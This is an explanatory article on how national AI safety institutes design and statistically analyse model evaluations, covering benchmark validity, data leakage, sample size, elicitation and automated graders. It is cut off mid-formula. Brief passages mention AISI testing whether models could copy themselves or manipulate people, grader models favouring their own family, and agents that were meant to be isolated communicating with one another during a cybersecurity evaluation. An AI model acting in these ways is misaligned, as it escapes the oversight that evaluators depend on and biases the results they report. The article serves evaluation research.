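# How a national AI safety institute should build its evaluation methods and use statisticians and data scientists

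## What AI safety institutes test, and why statisticians asked for a role

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports the results to ministers, regulators and the public. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Other governments have since set up their own, and some of these bodies no longer have "safety" in their name. The developer of a new model, the company that built it, has most of the detailed knowledge about it, so governments want their own staff who can give ministers a second opinion.

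The institutes mainly produce evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare several models on the same test. One attempt by a model at one question or task is called a run. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In other evaluations, testers may spend days trying to persuade a model to break its safety rules, give it a simulated computer network to see how far it can break in, or recruit members of the public and measure whether a conversation with the model changes their opinions.

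The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does all of these. Its published examples of research areas include cyber attacks, the strength of developers' safeguards, and whether a model could copy itself, carry out AI research on its own or manipulate people. It also lists chemistry and biology as dangerous subjects. AISI recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured that lag at six to ten months.

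A minister can use a finding like that as a rough estimate of how long a dangerous skill stays in a few companies' hands. But the two ranges overlap, and how confident we should be that the lag has really shrunk depends on how precisely AISI measured it each time. Statisticians specialise in this sort of problem, which is the main reason they have a role here.

### AISI and its place in government

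The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the time of the AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported the official explanation that the institute concentrates on serious risks with security implications, and noted a new team on criminal misuse. Ministers added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which later conflicted with part of what the statisticians wanted.

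AISI has no statute of its own. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers can move it or change its remit without a vote in Parliament, and it tests unreleased models by agreement because it has no power to compel access. Ministers did move it in 2026. The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and in *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, the government assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of Whitehall that supports the Prime Minister. (AISI's website still gives DSIT as its parent, which is out of date.)

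The move brought the testers closer to the Prime Minister. At the end of November he had AISI publish the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had briefed him on the growing risks. The drawback is that a test result passed from a laboratory to a Prime Minister in a few days will probably be reduced to a sentence or two, which leaves little room for error bars.

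In an annual report published eight days before the break-up, DSIT (2026) said AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employed just over 100 technical staff and had access agreements with the major developers. These agreements have given AISI early access to important models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October, AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

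The AI Security Institute (AISI) can afford a team of statisticians. It puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives £240 million as AISI's share of the multi-year settlement of June 2025, enough for a little over three and a half years at that rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), an announcement of 24 October ahead of the Budget, adds £120 million for testing new systems, research and the development of technical standards, but does not give a period for the spending. The addition would raise AISI's yearly budget by £30 million, or not quite half, if spread over four years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one.

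### The American centre and the international network

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute survived. That June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign systems, and test models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

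Like AISI, CAISI has no founding statute; the Commerce Department created it. It started with much less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, roughly an eighth of what AISI now gets annually. But CAISI is part of NIST, which has employed statisticians to advise its laboratories on measurement since the 1940s, so it can in principle consult them without having to hire its own, as AISI would.

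Other governments followed. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts organisations like AISI in ten other countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is slightly smaller. When it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The EU's representative, the AI Office, helps to enforce a law, while most of the others advise and test.

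In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with the UK as coordinator. Politics surely played a part, since the US and UK governments had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. But the new name also fits work the members were doing. In joint testing exercises, several institutes had run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results would match. Laboratories in other fields have long compared their instruments this way, and the comparison only makes sense if people treat a model's score as a measurement with an error.

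### How much a score can tell

Suppose a model attempts 200 questions, one run each, and gets 120 right. Its score is 60%. The 200 questions stand in for a much larger collection that the testers might have asked, and a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how far an estimate like this would typically vary if the testers repeated the study. For a percentage, the textbook formula multiplies the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones, divides by the number of questions and takes the square root:

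√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

So the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives roughly 53% to 67%. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions and calculated a new range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true value, which is the score the model would get on the whole larger collection.

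That is a wide range for a test with 200 questions. If a government wanted extra safeguards for any model whose true score is above 65%, this result would not settle whether the model needs them, even though the headline figure of 60% appears to put it below the threshold. Adding questions would narrow the range, but slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so testers would need 800 questions to cut it in half.

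The formula also assumes that the questions are independent random draws from the larger collection, which is often untrue of benchmarks. Twenty questions about the same piece of software give testers less information than twenty about different ones. And the interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. A score with a very narrow interval can still be badly misleading if the answer key is flawed, the test measures the wrong skill, or the testers never found the instructions that would have brought out the model's best performance.

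### What the Royal Statistical Society asked for

The Royal Statistical Society is the professional body for British statisticians and data scientists, with more than 7,000 members in the UK. After the general election of July 2024, when AISI was eight months old, it sent the incoming government a short list of requests on AI. The one that concerns AISI is in the Royal Statistical Society's *Post-election briefing*. The Society was friendly towards the institute and praised Inspect, the free software that AISI had released for running evaluations. Its complaint was about the state of the methods in general, where it saw six weaknesses:

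- Evaluators lean on narrow benchmarks for particular tasks and overlook how a model performs across many kinds of work.
- They share no standard criteria, so it is hard to compare one study's results with another's.
- Their test data often lack the variety of real language, and a model that does well on them may struggle in practice.
- They tend to test once, before release, although a model's performance can change afterwards.
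- They have to explain results to very different audiences, such as regulators, product designers and the people a product affects, and this is hard to do well.
- Their methods for assessing bias and fairness miss the subtler cases, along with some of the legal and ethical consequences.

The list is slightly surprising coming from statisticians, because none of the six items is the problem in the worked example above, that a score has a margin of error and readers need to know how large it is. The Society mentions uncertainty only later, among the things its members are good at. Most of its complaints concern earlier decisions about what to measure and on which data, and addressing them takes knowledge of the subject at least as much as formulas. For example, a statistician who can explain why a sample of hacking tasks is too narrow still needs someone who knows hacking to identify what is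 missing.

The Society proposed that AISI fund "a unit of statisticians and data scientists" whose only job would be to develop new evaluation methods. Its precedent was a health research programme that the National Health Service set up in 1993. The Society gave no headcount or budget for the unit, and did not explain how its staff would work with the people already running AISI's tests. It also cited no AI evaluation that had gone wrong for lack of a statistician, which would have been the most persuasive evidence. Its main example was software that reads medical scans, where evaluators can check the output against a known diagnosis and count the missed cases and false alarms. AISI often has to answer harder questions, such as whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, for which nobody has a list of correct answers.

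None of this makes the request a bad one. A professional body has an interest in posts for its members, and a three-page briefing is only a first proposal. But the Society had shown that evaluation had problems, while mostly asserting, without demonstrating, that a separate unit was the way to fix them.

### From the institute to the regulators

The Royal Statistical Society (2024) repeated its call for a unit inside AISI in a letter of 7 October to Chi Onwurah, the new chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. After that, the idea became less prominent in the Society's main statements on AI policy. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS position paper* (2025), a response to the government's AI action plan of that January, does not mention the unit. The Society said it would have liked more detail on how AISI would be enabled to build the infrastructure for evaluation.

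In the same paper, the Society went much further and proposed that AISI become a statutory body responsible for ensuring that all AI in the UK, or running on UK citizens' data, is ethical and open to audit. That would turn a research team that tests a few dozen leading models into a regulator of countless ordinary products. A technical staff of about 100 seems unlikely to manage both jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who also want AISI to branch out, warn against overstretching these staff, whom they regard as its most critical asset. Within weeks, the government instead narrowed AISI's remit, adding "security" to its name and removing bias, one of the six weaknesses the Society had identified, from its agenda.

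There is no public sign that AISI created the separate unit of statisticians the Society wanted. Neither AISI's description of its own organisation nor DSIT's account of its achievements includes one. AISI does have a research team for the science of evaluation, which works on how to design tests and analyse their scores. This covers a good part of what the Society had in mind, but AISI has not presented the team as a response to the Society or as a unit of statisticians. A firmer conclusion is difficult because the Society was vague about what it wanted.

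By 2026 the Society's attention had moved to the regulators who oversee particular sectors. They are the subject of the Royal Statistical Society's *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), a letter of 3 August to the Minister for AI that does not mention AISI. The letter draws on two papers that the Society had recently published, *AI is Statistics* and *AI Regulation Needs Statistics*. The Society worries that the UK's rules have developed faster than its ability to check whether AI systems comply with them. It recommends that somebody have clear responsibility for finding gaps in AI regulation, that regulators be able to demand evidence about high-risk systems, and that the government build up statistical expertise across the regulators, many of which lack it.

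In these papers, the Society mainly argues that AI systems are statistical by nature, and that this affects how people should evaluate them. This seems a weaker reason to hire statisticians than it sounds. Drugs are chemical by nature, but drug trials still need statisticians to estimate how often a treatment works, in whom, and with how much certainty. The Society makes a better argument in the same letter, that reliability and variation in performance are statistical questions whatever the systems' inner workings.

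The change of target makes some sense. Data that resemble real use, checks that continue after release and fairness between groups of people matter most where a hospital or a bank is using a product, which regulators oversee. But AISI's own need for sound methods has grown in the meantime. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the Prime Minister is offering AISI's evaluation expertise to AI companies and other countries.

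## Stating the question and sizing the test

A minister asks the national institute whether a model due for release in a few weeks could help an unskilled attacker. The literal answer is yes, since nearly any chatbot can explain how a phishing email works. To give an answer the minister can use, the testers have to settle which decision the result will inform, what ability to test, what number to estimate, which tasks to set, what to compare the model with and how many tasks they need. Each choice makes the question easier to answer but leaves out some of what the minister wanted to know.

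### The decision behind the question

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises advice from France's member of the Network, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, for testers who are short of time or money. They should start by establishing what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. The last requirement is the most demanding. If the minister would do the same thing after a high score as after a low one, the testers could make better use of their time on something else.

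The minister might be considering whether to warn hospitals to update their software, or whether to ask the developer for stronger safeguards before the release. The warning depends on how dangerous attackers are with all the tools they already have, while the request depends on how much this one model adds. If the minister has the request in mind, the testers can concentrate on a single model, but they will no longer be measuring the overall danger, and the minister may not notice. If attackers are already well equipped, a new model may add very little, and that finding would sound reassuring to people who run badly protected hospitals.

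The testers also need a risk model, which is an account of how an AI model's skill would lead to harm. In this case, an unskilled person picks a small organisation, asks the model how to get into its network, follows the instructions and steals some files. The Network's members have not agreed that every evaluation needs a risk model. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as unresolved, partly because some evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. But a question like the minister's seems to require one, because testers need to know where novices get stuck before they can tell which tasks are worth setting.

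### What the test is supposed to measure

The construct is the ability or tendency that an evaluation is meant to measure. Testers cannot observe it directly, as they could a person's height, so they infer it from answers to questions or attempts at tasks.

The minister's word "help" describes something that happens between a model and a person. The direct way to measure it is an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much access to a model improves people's performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* puts it in the language of medical trials: researchers treat the system's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect on human subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for these studies. ("SI" stands for super intelligence. CAISI has changed its name to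 match, and appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

With the release only weeks away, the testers will probably run a benchmark instead, which requires a construct that describes the model alone. A reasonable, testable one is the model's ability to complete the steps of a network break-in at which novices usually get stuck, given a plainly worded request with no expert hints. But the benchmark has no human participants, so it won't capture the effects of real novices mistyping commands, losing patience and failing to recognise a wrong answer.

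Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the testers chose multiple-choice questions about hacking because a computer can grade them in seconds. A model might score very well because it knows the vocabulary of computer security, even though it can't break into any system. An invalid test can also score a model too low, for instance when the model finds the flaw in a program but gives its answer in a format that the grading software rejects. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI's research blog, describe a milder case that is probably much more common, in which evaluators make claims about mathematical reasoning after measuring accuracy at answering maths problems.

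Psychologists developed two checks for this in the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same construct rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that those scores are less closely related to scores on tests of other things. For example, models that do well on a valid hacking benchmark should also do well on other hacking benchmarks, and that relationship should be closer than the one with scores on a general knowledge quiz. I expect discriminant validity to be harder to establish, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything.

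### How published benchmarks measure up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review with co-authors from AISI, examined how benchmark builders handle these choices. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of the conferences). It kept the 2,189 articles with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract.

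A language model, GPT-4o mini, then discarded articles that did not test what models can do, did not report scores on a benchmark, or needed audio or video. The team tested this step on 50 articles that people had already labelled, and the model achieved an F1 score of 84%. The F1 score combines the share of relevant articles that the model kept with the share of kept articles that were relevant. This screening left 522 articles for 29 expert reviewers, who applied the same criteria by hand, checked that each benchmark was new or substantially changed, and kept 445.

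The reviewers answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was for, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its builders made. The main weaknesses were these:

| Weakness that Bean and colleagues found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A contested definition, among benchmarks that had one | 47.8% |
| Only artificial tasks, constructed for the test | 28.5% |
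| Tasks that came at least partly from whatever data were easy to get | 39.3% |
| No comparison with human performance | 67.6% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 46.6% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with any statistics for comparing the results. This is better evidence for the Royal Statistical Society's complaint about evaluation methods than anything in the Society's own briefing. I think the contested definitions are the more serious finding. Someone can calculate the missing error bars years later if the builders kept the answers to each question, but a score for "harmlessness" is of little use when people disagree about what the word covers.

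The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Another team would surely have got different figures for judgement calls, such as whether a definition is contested. It is easier to tell whether an article contains a statistical test.

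The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and any tests that governments keep private, so it provides little evidence about the quality of AISI's own evaluations. It does cover public benchmarks that an institute in a hurry would borrow, and nearly every article it reviewed had at least one weakness.

### The official guidance

Two official documents now give guidance on these early steps. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks for language models. CAISI wrote the draft, and NIST invited comments on it from 30 January to 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The second is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July. NIST AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft, since NIST does not appear to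 have announced a final version and the Network linked to the January text when it completed its own guide.

The guides mostly agree on objectives. Both NIST and the Network want testers to write down what they are measuring and why before they run anything. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST also wants a record of whether each benchmark measures the construct itself or only a proxy. The agreement between the guides is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Network built on the American draft, and NIST (2026) had already said in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

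The Network asks for the same record and goes into more detail about proxies. It says testers who use a proxy should justify it with threat models, real uses and the knowledge of subject experts. They should also check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models, and inspect them by hand where possible. The Network also asks testers to define the construct precisely, state what the definition leaves out and measure the construct's components separately. Its wording on the construct follows the checklist in Bean and colleagues' review almost exactly. The review came out in late 2025 and had become intergovernmental advice by the following summer.

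The guides differ more in what they cover. NIST addresses anyone who tests AI, including developers and the companies that use their products, and devotes a third of the draft's structure to analysing and reporting results. The Network writes for outside evaluators who mostly use existing tests. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, although it asks for confidence intervals or something similar. It gives more space to elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do.

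Neither guide fits the minister's question well. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective where people are part of the process, as an unskilled attacker would be. The Network's guide excludes uplift studies, tests of safeguards and building new evaluations, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents (models that carry out a long task by themselves). A serious answer to the minister could easily need all of these. The guides will help most with routine comparisons of models, but for harder work an institute still has to rely on its staff's judgement.

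### From the construct to a number

Before testers can answer "How good is the model at break-ins?", they must define the estimand, which is the exact quantity that a statistical analysis sets out to estimate. This means saying which tasks they mean, under what settings, with how many attempts, and how they will combine the results. For the minister, they might choose the average probability that the model completes a task on a single run, over all tasks of the chosen kind, with its safeguards switched off. Specifying "all tasks of the chosen kind" matters because NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider collection they represent (generalized accuracy).

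If the developer agrees, testing the model with its safeguards switched off shows how much depends on them, but it cannot show how well they work.

An average also hides a good deal. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the objection that accuracy alone misses reliability. The researchers want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, with four parts:

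- **Consistency:** whether the model does the same thing when testers repeat a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when they reword the request or a tool breaks.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much damage its failures do.

They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and the models are now at least a year old.

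The statistical point holds whatever happens to newer models. Suppose models A and B both score 60% on a test of 100 tasks. A always completes the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40, while B has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If each model gets five attempts per task, A still completes 60 tasks, but B completes about 99 at least once, because the chance of five failures in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If a task counts only when all five attempts succeed, A again completes 60 and B only about 8.

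A bank would much prefer to employ A. An attacker who can try as often as they like might prefer B, so an unreliable model can be the more dangerous one. This depends heavily on whether the attacker can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Attackers can usually tell whether they have got into a network, but a novice may have no idea which of twelve steps went wrong. The Princeton researchers therefore seem right that accuracy is not enough, although for misuse the missing measure may be the success rate over several attempts rather than consistency. NIST partly anticipated this, since its draft, as the researchers acknowledge, already allows for high-stakes assessments that focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour.

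I will stay with a single run for the minister's test because it keeps the arithmetic simple, but the result will probably understate what a patient attacker could do.

### Choosing the tasks

Ideally, the testers would list every task of the chosen kind and draw some at random. No such list exists for break-ins, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used random sampling even in part. A sensible alternative is to divide a break-in into stages, ask security experts which kinds of task come up at each stage, and write or collect several of every kind.

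Existing tests are convenient, but they may have been designed for a different purpose. Hacking competitions publish plenty of puzzles that are trivial to grade, because a solver proves success by finding a hidden code, but people designed those puzzles to be solvable and fun. Bean and colleagues describe a similar problem with AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The people who set it choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

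The Network also warns that once testers decide to use any kind of automatic grading, they tend to drift towards constructs that a machine can score. It recommends making that decision deliberately, as a separate step in the design.

External validity is the degree to which results under test conditions carry over to the real world. It can fail even when construct validity is good. A benchmark might accurately measure skill at breaking into a practice network and still be a poor guide to real break-ins, because a real network has staff who notice odd traffic and cut off the intruder. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. An institute testing for crime cannot do much better, because it can't attack a real hospital, so its test leaves out the real target as well as the real attacker. It can build a realistic copy of a hospital's network, with simulated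 defenders, but each copy takes time and money, so the test will contain fewer tasks and the score will have a wider margin of error.

### Leaked questions, and the price of secrecy

Developers train language models on text that comes largely from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. A model trained on a benchmark question may recall the answer without being able to work it out, so its score can reflect memory as well as ability.

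The effect can be large compared with the differences that testers care about. Suppose a model would really succeed on 60% of new tasks, but one in eight of the test's tasks was in its training data and it remembers the solution to every one. Its expected score is

0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 100% = 65%

More tasks from the same source would not help, because the leaked share would stay the same. Leakage also distorts comparisons between models. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, which is more likely to contain the answers, so some of its apparent progress may come from leakage.

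Bean and colleagues think leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems that they otherwise consider generally valid. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same type, models did significantly worse on them, which probably means the originals had leaked. The review also describes a slower process that needs no leak. Developers keep whatever techniques raise their scores on a famous benchmark, and after a few years their methods suit that benchmark in particular.

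Test builders can mark their files with a unique string of characters so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this depends on the developers' cooperation. Where the subject allows it, test builders can write programs that generate new tasks. They can also keep the questions private, as the Network suggests, to reduce the risk. NIST is trying this on a larger scale with its AI Technology Evaluation, which uses test data that developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

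A drawback of keeping a benchmark private is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. The Princeton researchers discovered that wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, were making models look overconfident. When they used a subset of tasks without the known errors, nearly all the models' predictability scores improved. If the institute keeps a benchmark secret, its own staff have to catch such errors, and other people can't repeat the test or judge whether its tasks are a fair selection. Keller and colleagues list the effects of publishing benchmarks among the open questions in their field.

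According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods. It would withhold dangerous material, such as test data on cyber attacks or biological weapons, to prevent misuse and keep the data out of training sets. This seems about right for the minister's test, since a set of working break-in tasks should not be posted online. But withholding the tasks also hides the answer key, where errors do a lot of harm. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing harmless examples, retiring some tasks each year for outsiders to examine, and letting a few vetted experts see the rest.

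### Compared with what?

Whether a model "helps" depends on what it is compared with. The Network gives an internet search as an example of the status quo for an uplift study. The best open-weight model is a better baseline for the minister's decision, because new safeguards on a closed model will not much hinder an attacker who can download an equally good open one. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests that this baseline moves quickly and that the extra help a new model offers could shrink from alarming to ordinary within months.

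A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. If each new model is only slightly better than the open models of its day, every report will describe a small increase, even after the danger has become large. The institute should therefore publish the scores themselves as well as the difference. A human baseline would show what the scores mean. A score of 60% is much more worrying if novices with a search engine completed 5% of the tasks than if they completed 55%. The Network adds that such baselines need sound statistics of their own, so testing a few colleagues who happen to be available is not enough.

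### How many tasks?

The testers want to know whether the new model succeeds more often than the best open-weight model, and they suspect that the true rates are about 65% and 60%. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. A common convention is 80% power at the 5% significance level. Under this convention, the testers accept a one in five chance of missing the difference if it exists and a one in twenty chance of reporting one if the models are equal.

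If each model gets different questions, the usual formula for the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The part in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675, and the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. The answer is about 1,470 questions per model, or 2,940 altogether.

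The testers can write far fewer questions if they give both models the same ones. Some questions are hard for every model and others are easy for every model, and this shared variation cancels out when the testers look at the difference on each question. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the bracket shrinks by 2 × 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.2275), or about 0.234, and the requirement falls to about 730. At these success rates, a correlation of 0.5 means that the models are both right or both wrong on roughly 76% of the questions, compared with 53% if their results were unrelated. Because both models share one set, the testers have to write only a quarter as many questions in total. They will not know the correlation in advance and should estimate it from a small trial, since at 0.3 they would need about 1,030 questions.

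With only 200 shared questions and a correlation of 0.5, the power is about 31%. The institute would miss a real gap of five points more than two-thirds of the time, so finding no significant difference would offer almost no reassurance. The Network recommends power analysis where possible but does not suggest a target. The usual 80% is not obviously right for dangerous abilities, where missing a real increase may be worse than a false alarm. To reach 90% power, the testers would need about 980 questions.

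These totals are for the final test alone. The Network tells testers to use separate questions while they adjust prompts and settings, and suggests as a starting point that only 20–30% of the questions go into the final evaluation. At that share, 730 final questions would require a stock of between 2,400 and 3,700. The Network calls this a rule of thumb and says that a large collection can set aside a smaller share for tuning. If several tasks share a practice network, the testers will need more tasks.

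A test of 730 multiple-choice questions is manageable, but 730 realistic break-in tasks may be too many to build. If an expert needs one day to build and check each task, the full set would take one person more than three years. The testers might then go back to the minister and ask how large a gap would justify approaching the developer. If the answer is ten points, from 60% to 70%, about 180 shared tasks are enough at the same correlation. This is another reason to settle the decision first, because the testers need it to judge whether a test is big enough.

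Suppose the institute has time for 730 tasks and the scores come out as expected. It could then tell the minister that, with safeguards off and one attempt per task, the new model succeeds at break-in tasks of this kind about five percentage points more often than the best model anyone can download (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.5 points). It should add that no unskilled people took part, since a minister reading quickly will probably assume that some did.

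## Running the test and checking the grades

The testers now have 730 break-in tasks for the final score and two models to compare. They start with elicitation, which means adjusting the tools, prompts and settings each model works with. If they only pasted the tasks into a chat window, both models would probably do badly, because even a skilled hacker can't get far without a command line. A model will look weaker than it is if the testers do too little elicitation, and stronger than it is if they tune carelessly.

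### Elicitation, step by step

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises rules that the institute's science of evaluation team drew up over two months. Elicitation techniques, which are ways to get better performance from a model, include prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and scaffolds, which are programs that feed the result of each action back to the model so that it can keep working. According to AISI, these techniques can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would.

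Testers who follow AISI's protocol and the Network's guide would work roughly like this:

1. Measure a baseline with a plain prompt and standard tools, so that they can tell whether later changes help.
2. Split the tasks into three sets that do not overlap: two to five tasks to explore by hand, a tuning set for trying out changes, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at while tuning.
3. Fix a budget and a rule for when to stop.
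4. Run a small pilot to catch faults before paying for a full run.
5. Try changes on the tuning set, and log each one with the reason for it and its effect on the score, including the changes that did not help.
6. Freeze the settings and run the evaluation set for the reported score.

The third step is the least developed. Neither AISI's summary nor the Network's guide gives a stopping rule, so the testers have to write their own. They might allow ten working days per model, and stop sooner if five changes in a row fail to raise the tuning score by two points. Without a limit, they may well stop whenever the score matches what they expected. Both models should get the same limit, because otherwise part of the gap between their scores will come from differences in the testers' effort.

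The Network warns that companies hosting the same open-weight model can run it in ways that noticeably change its abilities. If the testers use a degraded copy as their baseline, the test will overstate how much extra help the new model gives attackers. They can check for this by comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores.

The kind of attacker a test assumes also limits what the testers may change. AISI uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing power. The minister's test assumes a novice, so the testers can fix the tools and the answer format but should not add expert hints.

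METR (2024), an independent group that evaluates AI models, separates real failures from spurious ones, which the model did not cause. If a run fails because the practice network is missing a piece of software, the testers can repair the fault and repeat the run, even in the final evaluation. If the model fails because it gives up too early, they can try to fix this on the tuning set, but they must count any such failures in the final evaluation. The testers should also look for faults among the passes, because repeating only failed runs can raise the score but not lower it.

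The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computation changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast the newest models seemed to be improving. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states the cap.

Tuning on the scored tasks has the opposite effect to weak elicitation. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, whatever the prompt, and the testers try 20 prompts on all of them. Each prompt's score will vary around 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points. The best of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the middle:

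60% + 1.87 × 4.9 points ≈ 69%

On tasks the testers had kept back, the winning prompt would score about 60% again, so they would be reporting nine points of luck as ability. The Network regards this failure to keep tuning and evaluation data separate as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

### Keeping the runs independent

The Network recommends several runs at each task, since a model's answers vary even when testers turn its randomness setting down to zero. But ten runs give ten runs' worth of information only if they are independent. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth this many independent ones:

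n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten runs with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7, independent runs. Testers who treated all ten as independent would report a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. Adding more runs would hardly help, because even a hundred would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent runs.

Some correlation between runs is unavoidable because every run at an easy task is likely to succeed. A hierarchical model, which treats runs as grouped within tasks, can allow for this in the analysis. Other correlation comes from how the testers run the test. One run may find files that an earlier run left behind, or a fault on a shared server may spoil every run that afternoon. The testers can prevent most of this by giving every run a fresh copy of the practice network and spreading the runs of both AI models over the same servers and days.

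METR reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation the month before. Analysts cannot treat such runs as independent, and would struggle to work out how many independent runs the runs are equivalent to.

### Automated graders

When a task ends with finding a hidden code, a short program can check the answer. Other parts of a break-in, such as explaining to a novice why a command failed, don't produce a code, so somebody has to judge the reply. With hundreds of tasks and several runs of each, the testers will probably use an automated grader, a second language model that marks the first one's answers against written criteria.

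UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* (2025) describes several biases that researchers have found in these graders. They tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, and can prefer longer answers, particular styles or certain keywords. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out AISI's method for measuring such biases during the evaluation itself. In a simple version, a human and an automated grader both mark answers from models A and B on a scale of 1 to 10. The analysis treats each mark as a reflection of an underlying score:

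φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

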